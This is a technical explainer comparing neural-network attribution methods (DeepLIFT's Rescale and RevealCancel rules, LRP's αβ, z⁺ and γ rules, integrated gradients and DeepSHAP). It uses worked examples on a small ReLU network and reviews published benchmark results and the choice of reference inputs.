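Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP-0 and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule give the same attributions if three conditions hold. The reference is all zeros, the network has no biases, and its activation functions output 0 when their input is 0. Under these conditions every unit is at zero in the reference run, so the Rescale factor becomes

[f(z) − 0] / (z − 0) = f(z)/z

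which is LRP's factor. The result covers tanh as well as the ReLU. With ReLUs, both methods also equal gradient × input.

Integrated gradients also gives the same attributions in that case. Without biases, scaling the input by a positive number scales every pre-activation by the same number, so no ReLU switches on or off between zero and the actual input. The gradient is therefore constant along that line, and its average equals the gradient at the input. Any disagreement among these four methods on a ReLU network with a zero reference must come from the biases.

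Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, omit the condition on biases when they describe the result. The network in the running example shows that the condition is necessary, since the two methods disagree there despite a zero reference and ReLU activations.

A bias changes the inputs' shares only if it puts some unit on the other side of zero at the reference. Hobson's unit, with its bias of 5, is active on both the input and the reference, so both methods assign the same 1 and −0.99 to its inputs. LRP also assigns 5 to the bias because it divides the whole output of 5.01, whereas DeepLIFT divides only the change of 0.01, which the inputs' shares already add up to. The running network's bias of −1 is smaller but does affect the inputs' shares, because it makes the second unit inactive at the reference.

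In their 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues wrote that DeepLIFT gives better results than LRP because real networks usually have biases. The mechanism is right, but the paper's evidence was a visual comparison of heatmaps and DNA scores, including a case where the gradient method missed one of two patterns that DeepLIFT found. Whether the bias should get a share of the attribution also depends on the question. For example, "mostly because of the bias" is a good answer to why an output is 5.01.

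### Integrated gradients

DeepLIFT's attributions for the running network, 8/3 and −5/3, match those from integrated gradients in the first section because the two methods always agree on a network with one hidden layer and a linear output.

Integrated gradients moves the input along a straight line from x⁰ to x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂xᵢ (x⁰ + α(x − x⁰)) dα

In the first hidden layer, each pre-activation is a weighted sum of the inputs, so it moves from zⱼ⁰ to zⱼ at a constant rate. The average slope of the activation function along the way is therefore [f(zⱼ) − f(zⱼ⁰)] / (zⱼ − zⱼ⁰). This is the Rescale factor, which is 2/3 for the running network's second unit. The other numbers on each path are fixed weights, so averaging the gradient gives the same result as Rescale.

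With a second hidden layer, this argument fails. Take

y = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) + x₂ − 1)

at (2, 1), with reference (0, 0). The inner unit's pre-activation goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its Rescale factor is 1/2. The same is true of the outer unit. The multiplier for x₁ is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and x₁ changes by 2, so its contribution is 1/2. The multiplier for x₂ is 1/2, its change is 1, and its contribution is also 1/2.

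Integrated gradients follows the straight line on which the input is (2α, α). The inner unit becomes active at α = 1/2. After that, the outer pre-activation is (2α − 1) + α − 1 = 3α − 2, which becomes positive at α = 2/3. The gradient is (0, 0) up to that point and (1, 1) for the last third. Its average is (1/3, 1/3), so integrated gradients assigns 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂.

The methods differ for two reasons. Rescale treats the outer pre-activation as if it moved steadily from −1 to 1, but the pre-activation actually moves slowly until the inner unit becomes active and then three times as fast. Rescale also multiplies the two units' average slopes as if the slopes were unrelated, but the inner unit is always active when the outer one is. Both Shapley values are 1/2 here, because neither input can raise the output alone. Rescale happens to match them, but it didn't in the running network.

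Sundararajan and colleagues object that methods like DeepLIFT and LRP depend on how a network is built as well as on what it computes. They call the missing property implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every input should always get the same attributions. For example, these two functions are equal everywhere:

A = ReLU(x₁ − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

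A and B compute the same function, because the extra ReLU in B only matters when x₁ is below 1, where both outputs are zero. At (3, 1) with reference (0, 0), both outputs rise from 0 to 1. Rescale assigns x₁ and x₂ attributions of 3/2 and −1/2 in A, but 2 and −1 in B. Integrated gradients assigns 3/2 and −1/2 in both, since it uses only the gradient of the overall function.

Sundararajan and colleagues say the failure occurs because the chain rule doesn't hold for "discrete gradients", the ratios of finite changes that these methods use. However, the chain rule does hold exactly if each step has only one input, because the ratios cancel. The problem arises when a unit combines several inputs, because its change can then be divided among them in many ways, and the division depends on where the intermediate units are in the network.

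Sarpong and Commey list the Rescale rule as implementation-invariant, which the example of A and B contradicts. They also state that Rescale and integrated gradients coincide as the change in the input becomes small. This is true if the change is too small to switch any ReLU, but both methods then reduce to the gradient times the change. That gives little reason to expect them to coincide when a photograph is compared with a black image.

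Integrated gradients takes more computation than DeepLIFT. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate 20 to 300 gradient evaluations for each explanation, because software has to approximate the integral by sampling points on the line. With five evenly spaced midpoints on the running network, the second hidden unit is active at three of them, so its average slope is 3/5 instead of 2/3. The attributions are then 2.8 and −1.6, which sum to 1.2 instead of 1, so completeness is only approximate with so few steps. DeepLIFT needs no sampling, and its attributions for this network sum to exactly 1.

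### Comparisons on trained networks

The small examples show that the methods can differ, but not how often they do in practice. Ancona and colleagues investigated this in 2017 with the Sensitivity-n test from the first section, which measures how well the summed attributions of n inputs predict the fall in output when those inputs are all set to zero. They tried values of n from 1 to about 80% of the inputs. Their networks included two classifiers for digits, each trained with four activation functions, a small classifier for the CIFAR-10 photographs, the much larger image classifier Inception V3, and two networks that classified film reviews.

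The motivating example was an image of a zero for which two methods gave different attributions. Integrated gradients highlighted the empty middle of the digit, while occlusion, which sets one pixel at a time to zero and records the change in the output, did not. When pixels were removed in order of importance, occlusion's ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the integrated gradients ranking had the larger effect. Removing one pixel from the middle may change the output little even though removing many changes it a lot, so occlusion was right about single pixels and integrated gradients about larger groups.

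The wider test showed the same pattern. Occlusion is exact by construction when one input is removed (n = 1), but its correlation with the real changes in output fell steadily as n grew. Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for the combined effect of many inputs. They consider DeepLIFT a good and faster approximation of integrated gradients because the two usually gave very similar results. The exception was a film-review network that multiplies units together, where DeepLIFT's attributions no longer sum to the change in output. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether an input raised or lowered the output.

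Ancona and colleagues scaled their images to run from −1 to 1, with the digits' background at −1, so their zero reference was a uniformly grey image and "removing" a pixel meant painting it grey. A background pixel could therefore receive an attribution, which can't happen in Shrikumar and colleagues' digit experiment, where the background is zero. Because the test used zero for both the reference and removed pixels, we can't tell from it how the methods would do if a different value represented absence.

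Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, compared methods on synthetic tabular data where each variable's true effect was known. The outcome was the sum of these separate effects plus noise. They trained ReLU networks on the data and correlated each variable's attributions with its true effects. Rescale and integrated gradients again behaved very similarly. LRP-0 did well on linear effects but clearly worse on non-linear ones. When the variables were not centred on zero, using their averages as the reference restored much of the lost accuracy.

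Koenen and Wright conclude that the methods disagree mostly because they use different baselines. Their results support this for the kind of data they used, but that data had no interactions between variables. The two-layer example above depends on an interaction, so a test on purely additive effects probably understates how much Rescale and integrated gradients can differ.

No method wins consistently in comparisons on images. *DeepFaith* (2025) ranks explanation methods by ten measures of faithfulness and averages the ranks, so lower is better. On three networks that classify OCT scans, a type of medical image, DeepLIFT ranked better than integrated gradients on one (5.8 against 7.8), slightly worse on another (7.8 against 7.6), and much worse on the third (8.1 against 4.8). *H-Sets* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that DeepLIFT and LRP sometimes produce sparse maps,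 but that these maps are not consistently faithful.

### Choosing a reference

In Koenen and Wright's 2024 study, one variable averaged 2 and added its own value to the outcome. Its average attribution was about 2 when the reference was zero, and its attributions were centred on zero when the reference was the variable's mean.

Averaging over several references makes the result depend less on any one of them. DeepSHAP, also called DeepLIFT/SHAP, runs DeepLIFT once for each reference and averages the results. For the running network, reference (0, 0) gives 8/3 and −5/3, and reference (1, 1) gives 1 and 0. The averages are 11/6 and −5/6, which still add up to 1 because the output is zero at both references. In general, the total is the actual output minus the average output over the references. In another of Koenen and Wright's simulations, where only half of the 20 variables affected the outcome,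 methods that averaged over many references were better at identifying those variables than methods that used a single reference.

Genomics has come closest to a standard choice of reference. A common one is a dinucleotide shuffle, which rearranges the DNA sequence while preserving how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs. This breaks up the motifs but keeps the overall composition, so the attributions concentrate on the motifs. Tangermeme's main attribution function, documented in *deep lift shap*, uses 20 shuffles per sequence by default. *ChromBPNet*, *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements* and *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* also use 20, while *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in vivo* uses 100.

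A single shuffled reference isn't enough, as tangermeme's *Tutorial A3* shows using a random sequence that contains two copies of the same motif. With one reference, several letters in the second copy received zero attribution because the shuffled sequence had the same letters in those positions by chance, and DeepLIFT only attributes differences from the reference. With more references, the attributions for the two copies became similar, and the gains became smaller as the number of references rose towards 50.

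Other choices are also in use. *EssTFNet* builds its reference from the background frequencies of the four letters. *Regression convolutional neural network models implicate peripheral immune regulatory variants* uses all zeros, which represents a sequence of unknown letters. Some researchers use other methods instead of DeepLIFT. *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences* averages integrated gradients over ten shuffles, and *Context-aware sequence-to-function model of human gene regulation* scores DNA letters with gradient × input. The author of tangermeme's tutorial doubts that anyone knows the best reference, partly because there is no clear way to evaluate one. Using 20 shuffles is a sensible convention that nobody has shown to be correct.

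### What the software computes

Captum, a widely used attribution library for PyTorch, uses a reference of zero if the user doesn't supply one, according to its *DeepLift* documentation page. Depending on how the user scaled the data, zero can represent a black image, a grey one or an average patient.

Because the attributions should add up to the change in output, software can check whether they do. Captum can return the discrepancy, which it calls the convergence delta, and tangermeme warns the user if it exceeds 0.001. A common cause of failure is a non-linear layer that the library doesn't recognise and therefore treats as linear. In tangermeme's example, which uses a model of protein binding, the discrepancies ranged from 0.66 to 1.40 over 20 references and fell to about one ten-millionth after the author registered the missing layer. A small discrepancy doesn't show that the change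 in output is divided correctly among the inputs, since the Shapley values and the Rescale attributions for the network in the running example differ and both would pass the check.

Captum's version of DeepLIFT offers only the Rescale rule. Koenen and Wright's R package innsight also includes RevealCancel, DeepLIFT's other rule for non-linear units, which treats positive and negative contributions separately.

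## Should positive and negative contributions pass through a ReLU separately?

The Rescale rule multiplies every contribution to a ReLU's pre-activation by the same factor, whether it raised or lowered the pre-activation. If one input cancels another inside the unit, this can hide that both mattered. DeepLIFT's alternative, RevealCancel, uses one factor for the inputs that raised the pre-activation and another for those that lowered it. This brings the attributions closer to the Shapley values in the examples below, but it can also assign importance to the inputs of units that never fired, though that importance may be only noise.

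### The minimum of two numbers

A network needs only one ReLU to compute the smaller of two numbers:

min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂)

If i₁ is larger, the ReLU outputs i₁ − i₂, and subtracting that from i₁ leaves i₂. If i₂ is larger, the ReLU outputs 0, so the result is i₁.

For the input (3, 1) and the reference (0, 0), the ReLU's pre-activation and output both rise from 0 to 2, so the Rescale factor is 1. The first input, i₁, contributes 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, for a total of 0. The second, i₂, contributes 1, which is the whole output. If i₂ were larger than i₁, the ReLU would output 0, its factor would be 0, and i₁ would get all the credit, so Rescale always gives all the credit to the smaller input.

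The gradient and gradient × input do the same, because the output responds only to the smaller input. Integrated gradients does too, because the smaller input stays smaller along the whole straight line from (0, 0).

Shrikumar and colleagues call this misleading because the contribution of i₂ depends on i₁. If i₁ were 0, raising i₂ from 0 to 1 would leave the minimum at 0. The attributions also jump, with all the credit going to i₂ at (1.01, 1) and to i₁ at (1, 1.01). Giving i₂ all the credit at (3, 1) makes sense for small changes around that point, where only i₂ limits the output. But DeepLIFT is meant to explain the whole rise from 0 to 1, which neither input could have produced alone.

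### The two-player game inside a unit

RevealCancel begins by sorting the terms wᵢΔxᵢ, the amounts by which the inputs changed the pre-activation. The positive terms add up to Δz⁺ and the negative ones to Δz⁻. If z⁰ is the pre-activation at the reference and f is the activation function, the rule divides the change in the unit's output into

Δy⁺ = ½ [f(z⁰ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰)] + ½ [f(z⁰ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁻)]

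Δy⁻ = ½ [f(z⁰ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰)] + ½ [f(z⁰ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁺)]

The positive inputs then share Δy⁺ in proportion to their terms, and the negative inputs share Δy⁻ in the same way. The multipliers are therefore Δy⁺/Δz⁺ and Δy⁻/Δz⁻.

These are the Shapley values of a game with two players, the total positive change and the total negative change. In each formula, the first bracket is what the player adds if it joins first, and the second is what it adds if it joins second. For the ReLU in min(3, 1), Δz⁺ is 3 and Δz⁻ is −1.

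| Order of arrival | Positive change adds | Negative change adds |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, then negative | 3 − 0 = 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Negative, then positive | 2 − 0 = 2 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average | 2.5 | −0.5 |

The network subtracts the ReLU's output from i₁, so i₁ gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and i₂ gets 0.5. For any two positive inputs, RevealCancel gives each of them half the minimum, as the exact Shapley value does.

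If we add the two formulas, everything cancels except f(z⁰ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰), the change in the unit's output. RevealCancel therefore keeps DeepLIFT's completeness.

Sarpong and Commey describe Rescale as the rule for monotone nonlinearities, functions that never fall as their input rises, and RevealCancel as the rule for pairs of opposing effects. The ReLU is monotone, and in the min example it also receives opposing effects, so both rules apply and one has to choose between them.

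### The running network

At (2, 1) with reference (0, 0), RevealCancel gives the following results for the two hidden units.

| Hidden unit | Δz⁺ and Δz⁻ | Δy⁺ and Δy⁻ | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 and −1 | 3.5 and −0.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Second | 3 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 |

Subtracting the second row's shares from the first row's gives 13/6 for x₁ and −7/6 for x₂, which add up to 1. The Shapley values are 2 and −1. RevealCancel differs from each by 1/6, while Rescale, which gives 8/3 and −5/3, differs from each by 2/3.

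The remaining error comes from the second unit. Both inputs raise its pre-activation, so there are no negative contributions to separate from the positive ones, and RevealCancel gives the same answer as Rescale. The exact Shapley values for that unit are 1.5 and 0.5 because x₁ alone can push the unit past its threshold and x₂ alone can't. RevealCancel doesn't account for this difference because it groups the two inputs and treats them as one player.

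The difference is larger at (1, 3), where x₂ switches the first hidden unit off, an effect that LRP-0 and Rescale with reference (0, 0) did not capture. RevealCancel accounts for the output of 2 that the unit's positive change of 2 would have produced by itself, and it assigns 1 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. Over the whole network, RevealCancel attributes 1/4 to x₁ and −13/4 to x₂. The Shapley values are 1/2 and −7/2, and Rescale's attributions are −3/4 and −9/4. RevealCancel therefore gets the sign of x₁'s attribution right, unlike Rescale.

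Separating positive and negative contributions doesn't make a unit's attributions exact when several contributions have the same sign. Consider ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) at (1, 1, 1) with reference zero, where either x₂ or x₃ alone is enough to cancel x₁ and make the output zero. RevealCancel assigns 1/2, −1/4 and −1/4, while the Shapley values are 1/3, −1/6 and −1/6. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) explains such differences by writing a network's output as a sum of effects of single inputs and interaction effects of groups of inputs, then working out how each method divides them. The Shapley value divides an interaction equally among all the inputs involved. If the interaction includes both positive and negative contributions, RevealCancel gives half to each side, however many inputs that side has.

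### Units that never fire

RevealCancel can pass contributions back through a unit that is silent in both the reference run and the actual run. In that case three of the four values of f in the formulas are zero, and what is left is

Δy⁺ = ½ f(z⁰ + Δz⁺) and Δy⁻ = −½ f(z⁰ + Δz⁺)

The positive inputs receive half of what they would have produced on their own, and the negative inputs receive the same amount with a minus sign, whereas Rescale gives both zero.

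Suppose that a unit has a pre-activation of 0 at the reference, and that some of its inputs now add 4 and others subtract 5. The unit still outputs 0, but RevealCancel assigns 2 to the positive inputs and −2 to the negative ones. This is sensible if the negative inputs are suppressing something, as x₂ does at (1, 3). But the unit might be a pattern detector applied to a random stretch of data, some of which fits the pattern by chance. Then there was no pattern to suppress, and the 2 and −2 are noise. A layer with hundreds of detectors can produce a lot of this noise. Because the two amounts cancel, checking that the attributions add up to the change in output will not reveal the problem.

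Shrikumar and colleagues warned about this when they introduced the rule, and recommended Rescale for units whose inputs are only noise below the threshold. A bias that puts the threshold high enough also prevents the problem. If the same unit started at −10, the positive inputs could not activate it even without the negative inputs, and both rules would assign zero.

Shrikumar and colleagues had to add a special case to the Linear rule so that contributions could pass through silent units, whose positive and negative parts cancel. The rule normally assigns everything a unit passes upward to the positive or negative side of the next unit, depending on the sign of the unit's weighted change. For a silent unit, that change is zero and has no sign. The rule then uses half the weight for each side, because a multiplier of zero would block both parts.

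### Digits and DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues tested RevealCancel on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Their network had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and was 99.2% accurate. They tried to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels, for example an 8 into a 3 or a 6. They scored every pixel for both classes, subtracted the target's score from the original's, and erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image). They then measured how far this moved the network's log-odds towards the target digit, over 1,000 test images of the original digit.

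RevealCancel beat the other backward methods, including integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU. Using Rescale instead in some layers made the results worse. The test measures how erasing pixels affects the network, which is better than comparing heatmaps by eye. But it suits the method, since an erased pixel is set to zero, the same value the reference uses for absence. It also involves only one small network and very simple images.

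Their second experiment used the simulated DNA from the previous section, with up to three copies each of the motifs for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. The network had two convolutional layers, an averaging layer and one fully connected layer. It predicted separately whether both motifs were present, whether GATA1 was present and whether TAL1 was present.

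A good method should give TAL1 motifs high scores for the TAL1 label and low scores for the GATA1 label. For the "both" label, it should give both motifs high scores, and higher scores when they occur together. The "both" label resembles the min example, because strong evidence for one motif can't make up for the absence of the other. To compare the methods, Shrikumar and colleagues took the five best matches to each motif in every test sequence and added up the importance scores of their letters.

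For the "both" label, gradient × input, integrated gradients and Rescale sometimes gave a total importance of zero or less to a strong TAL1 match in a sequence that contained both TAL1 and GATA1 motifs. RevealCancel and guided backpropagation multiplied by the input never did, but the latter wrongly gave TAL1 motifs positive importance for the GATA1 label and didn't score the motifs higher when they occurred together.

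However, using RevealCancel in every layer produced noisy scores. The scores were cleanest with RevealCancel in the fully connected layer and Rescale in the two convolutional layers. Shrikumar and colleagues think this is because the convolutional units act as motif detectors, and the input to a detector that doesn't fire may be random sequence. The fully connected layer combines evidence about the two motifs, which would explain why separation helps there.

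The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for less noise is a set of scatter plots and an example sequence. In the two experiments, replacing RevealCancel with Rescale gave worse results on digits but better results in the convolutional layers on DNA, so someone with a new network would have to try both. In Koenen and Wright's innsight, Rescale is the default and the user can choose a rule for the whole network.

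### Shapley values for parts of a network

Lundberg and Lee extended the connection with game theory in 2017. In their theorem, only Shapley values meet three conditions together, and they noted that DeepLIFT already met two of them. Their original version of DeepSHAP computes Shapley values for small components of a network, turns them into multipliers, and passes these backward with DeepLIFT's chain rule. This works well for components whose Shapley values can be computed exactly and quickly. For example, they found a way to compute the Shapley values for the maximum of M inputs in a number of steps proportional to M² instead of M × 2ᴹ.

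Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) interpreted DeepLIFT's two rules in terms of Shapley values in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*. Rescale treats a unit's total pre-activation as the only player, computes its exact Shapley value, and divides that value among the inputs in proportion to their terms. RevealCancel does the same with two players, the positive and negative contributions. Their 2021 paper, *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, generalised this to any number of groups, K. The result is exact for the unit when every input has its own group, but the number of times the activation function must be evaluated grows exponentially with K. Rescale needs two evaluations per unit, RevealCancel needs four, and a version with ten groups would need 1,024.

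The groups don't have to be divided at zero, either. In 2019 Chen and colleagues tried a variant called RevealCancel-Mean, which apparently splits the inputs at their mean contribution. They tested it on the function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 100), with a reference of zero and 100 inputs drawn at random between −1,000 and 1,000. The variant came much closer to the exact Shapley values than Rescale did, and slightly closer than the original RevealCancel. In the running network at (2, 1), a split at the mean would put x₁ and x₂ in different groups at both hidden units, and the attributions would be exactly 2 and −1. Both examples are easy cases, though, since one is a single ReLU with four inputs and the other is a network with one hidden layer and two inputs.

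Computing exact values for every unit would still not make the values for a deep network exact. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes DeepLIFT's results as biased estimates of Shapley values, because of its local approximations and the chain rule that joins them. The review covers two alternatives. Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP) passes probability distributions through the network instead of single values. It had less bias than DeepLIFT in tests, but it needs many more evaluations of the model. Shapley Explanation Networks restrict the architecture so that each hidden unit has few inputs, which makes exact values practical to compute, but they can't explain existing networks built another way.

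### What DeepSHAP became

The 2017 version of DeepSHAP used a single reference, the average input. Chen and colleagues proved in 2019 that this is wrong for non-linear models if one wants Shapley values relative to a set of references. One has to average the attributions over the references, as in the previous section. For the running network, averaging over the references (0, 0) and (1, 1) explained a change of 1. The output at their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), is 0.5, so using the midpoint as the reference explains a change of only 0.5.

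Chen and colleagues illustrated the benefit of using several reference images with a network that classifies small colour photographs. With one black reference image, dark pixels got little attribution even when they made up the object, such as a black horse. With 1,000 random training images as references, which took 1,000 backward passes, the dark parts of the object got more attribution.

A set of references also lets the user choose which comparison the attributions explain. In Chen and colleagues' 2021 paper, a network predicted whether people would die within fifteen years. When the references were the general population, a 74-year-old man's prediction depended mostly on his age and sex. When they were other older men, his sex no longer mattered and his physical activity mattered much more.

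The same paper extended the method to chains of different models. A bank might use a credit score from another company's model as an input to its own. The bank works out how much the score contributed to its prediction and sends that number to the company. The company divides it by the change in the score and multiplies the result by each feature's contribution to that change. Neither has to reveal its model, but both must use the same references. Chen and colleagues tested DeepSHAP on a chain that fed a neural network's features into decision trees to recognise handwritten zeros. It was about ten times faster than KernelSHAP, LIME and IME, which rerun the model on altered inputs. When they removed the top 10% of positive or negative pixels, DeepSHAP predicted the effect better than KernelSHAP and LIME, and about as well as IME.

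But DeepSHAP uses Rescale rather than RevealCancel for its neural networks, so the best-known descendant of the Shapley interpretation doesn't separate positive and negative contributions. The step between models doesn't either. If two features of the credit score offset each other exactly, the score doesn't change and both features get zero, even if each had a large effect. Chen and colleagues suggest using DeepSHAP for debugging and finding leads, and prefer exact methods or simpler models for high-stakes decisions where those are feasible. In 2019 they had also called for more tests of RevealCancel.

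### Splitting the whole network

RevealCancel separates positive and negative changes at one unit at a time. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, separate them throughout the network. They rewrite a trained ReLU network f as the difference of two networks, g − h, whose weights are all positive or zero. Both are monotone, so raising an input can never lower their outputs, and both are convex, so their slopes can only increase along any straight line. The method relies on the identity

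ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

Each unit carries two numbers instead of one. The first collects everything that would raise the pre-activation and the second everything that would lower it, with a and b as the totals. The unit passes on max(a, b) and b separately, and a negative weight in the next layer swaps their roles. For the running network, the result is

g = max(2x₁, x₂) + 1

h = max(x₁ + x₂, 1) + x₂

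At (2, 1), g is 5 and h is 4, and their difference is the original output, 1. At (1, 3), the first hidden unit outputs 0 in the original network but carries 3 in both streams of the split version, so it still holds information about its inputs.

Splitting the network doesn't by itself change a gradient-based explanation. At (2, 1), gradient × input divides g into 4 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and 1 for the constant, and it divides h into 2 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. Subtracting h's attributions from g's gives 2 for x₁, −2 for x₂ and 1 for the constant, which are the LRP-0 attributions. This always happens because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. Any improvement must come from looking at one stream separately or from changing how the gradients flow.

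When positive and negative contributions are kept separate, they can't cancel, so the values grow with every layer. In the late layers of VGG16, an image classifier, they reached about 10¹⁸, with numerical errors of about 10⁹. Partly to control this growth, Zimmermann and Loho rescale the values on the forward pass and subtract an offset from the gradients on the backward pass. A setting α determines the size of the offset. At α = 0 the method uses the true gradients of the split network, and at α = 0.5 it uses a multiple of the original network's gradient.

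They built three methods on the split network: SplitGrad, which uses the gradients; SplitCAM, which multiplies them by a layer's activations; and SplitLRP, which applies the ε-rule. They tested these on 566 photographs with outlines of the objects. One measure, the pointing game, is the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. Another, pixel flipping, removes pixels in order of importance and measures how quickly the class score falls, with higher numbers for faster falls. These are the results for SplitGrad at one late layer of VGG16:

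| α | Pointing game | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (original gradient, scaled) | 0.898 | 1.527 |
| 0.4 | 0.947 | 1.581 |
| 0.35 | 0.956 | 1.448 |
| 0 (true split gradient) | 0.401 | 1.247 |

A partial split points to the object more often than the original gradient does, but the full split does much worse. The gain in pixel flipping, the measure closest to faithfulness, is small and disappears at α = 0.35. A random ranking of the pixels scores 1.585, so none of these maps does better than chance on that measure at this layer.

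SplitCAM also trades pointing-game accuracy against pixel-flipping performance. On VGG16, its best version for the pointing game scored 0.938, against 0.887 for the best competing method, but only 1.590 for pixel flipping. Another version, at an earlier layer, scored 2.404 for pixel flipping, slightly below the 2.474 of LayerCAM, the method it adapts, and 0.836 for pointing. On a second classifier, ResNet18, SplitCAM and LayerCAM had nearly equal pointing scores of 0.972 and 0.971. Zimmermann and Loho's claim of state-of-the-art results holds for locating objects in VGG16. But a map can highlight an object without showing how the network used it, and the evidence that SplitCAM is more faithful is weak.

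The methods take about 0.3 to 0.6 seconds per image, compared with 0.02 for DeepLIFT, although Zimmermann and Loho expect better code to reduce this. The user also has to choose a layer and α, and the best choices differ between measures. More seriously, when Zimmermann and Loho replaced the weights of VGG16's last three layers with random numbers, SplitLRP's maps ranked the pixels almost exactly as before.

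They also trained networks on handwritten digits as a difference of two such parts from the start. When h received the image with black and white reversed, the gradient of g highlighted the strokes that were present, and the gradient of h highlighted missing strokes, which LRP-0 can't show on a black background. Median accuracy rose from 98.39% to 98.58% for a fully connected network but fell from 99.19% to 98.17% for a convolutional one.

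Most work on separating signs has used LRP instead of DeepLIFT. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes RevealCancel and LRP's αβ-rule with the same formula, which divides one amount among the positive inputs and another among the negative inputs. RevealCancel calculates the two amounts from the unit's activation function, while the αβ-rule uses weights that the user fixes in advance.

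## What happens when LRP favours positive contributions?

Several LRP rules treat positive and negative contributions differently. They limit how much relevance can grow as it propagates back through the network, which usually makes heatmaps smoother, but they shrink, distort or delete the evidence against an output. Deep Taylor decomposition, the best-known attempt to derive one of these rules from theory, leaves so many free choices that it can't show that the rule is the right one.

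### When a share exceeds the whole

If the terms of a unit's weighted sum are 10 and −9.9, they add up to 0.1, so LRP-0 gives them shares of 100 and −99. These shares still add up to 1, so conservation doesn't rule out such large values.

The messages needn't be huge, because the unit's relevance is small too. But they are much larger than the relevance being divided among them, and this can happen in every layer. In the running network at (2, 1), the absolute relevances sum to 1 at the output, 5 in the hidden layer and 9 in the messages below it, while the signed sum stays at 1 only because positive and negative amounts cancel. After dozens of layers, a pixel's attribution may be a small difference between large opposing amounts, so a slight change in the image can change it a lot.

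### The αβ-, z⁺- and γ-rules

Bach and colleagues proposed the αβ-rule along with LRP-0 and the ε-rule. It divides the positive and negative terms separately. Let zᵢⱼ⁺ be the term from input i if it is positive and 0 otherwise, let zᵢⱼ⁻ be the term if it is negative and 0 otherwise, and let zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ be the totals, including the bias. Then

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α × zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ − β × zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) × Rⱼ

Both fractions lie between 0 and 1. The positive terms together receive α times the unit's relevance and the negative terms receive −β times it, so conservation requires α − β = 1. A common choice is α = 2 and β = 1. For the terms 10 and −9.9, this gives shares of 2 and −1 instead of 100 and −99.

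With α = 1 and β = 0, the negative terms get nothing. This is the z⁺-rule:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺) × Rⱼ

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) points out that another attribution method, Excitation Backprop, turned out to be the same rule.

The γ-rule keeps the negative terms but gives the positive ones extra weight:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / (zⱼ + γzⱼ⁺) × Rⱼ

LRP-γ is the same as LRP-0 when γ = 0, and it approaches the z⁺ rule as γ grows. For the terms 10 and −9.9, setting γ = 1 doubles the 10, so the shares become 20/10.1 and −9.9/10.1, or about 1.98 and −0.98. If the denominator includes the bias, the positive shares of an active ReLU unit add up to at most 1 + 1/γ.

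### What each rule hides

These are the results for the running network at (2, 1), where the output is 1.

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| γ = 1 | 1.31 | −0.41 | 0.10 |
| z⁺ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 8/3 | −8/3 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 1, but the rows describe the network very differently. Under z⁺, the output's only positive term is the 3 from the first hidden unit, so that unit gets all the relevance. That unit's only positive term is the 4 from x₁, so x₁ then gets all the relevance. The second hidden unit gets none, although it lowers the output by 2. x₂ also gets none, although setting it to zero would raise the output from 1 to 3.

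The γ-rule keeps x₂'s negative sign but makes its effect look small. At the output, γ = 1 turns the terms 3 and −2 into 6 and −2, so the hidden units receive 1.5 and −0.5. The rule then gives positive terms more weight again in the hidden layer. By γ = 10, the attributions are 1.045, −0.047 and 0.002. How strongly x₂ appears to reduce the output therefore depends partly on the user's choice of γ.

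With α = 2 and β = 1, the evidence against the output is easy to see, but its size is unreliable. The positive and negative terms of a unit always receive relevance in the ratio 2 to −1, whatever their sizes. The first hidden unit's terms, 4 and −1, receive relevance of 4 and −2. If the terms had been 100 and −0.01, the −0.01 would still have received half as much relevance as the 100.

The rule does not conserve relevance if a unit has no negative terms. The positive terms still receive twice the unit's relevance, but no terms receive −1 times it, so the unit passes on double what it was given. This happens in the running network if one leaves the biases out of the backward pass. The second hidden unit has a relevance of −1 and sends −4/3 to x₁ and −2/3 to x₂, a total of −2. The inputs' attributions then sum to 0, while the output is 1. Using α = 1 and β = 0 at such units restores conservation.

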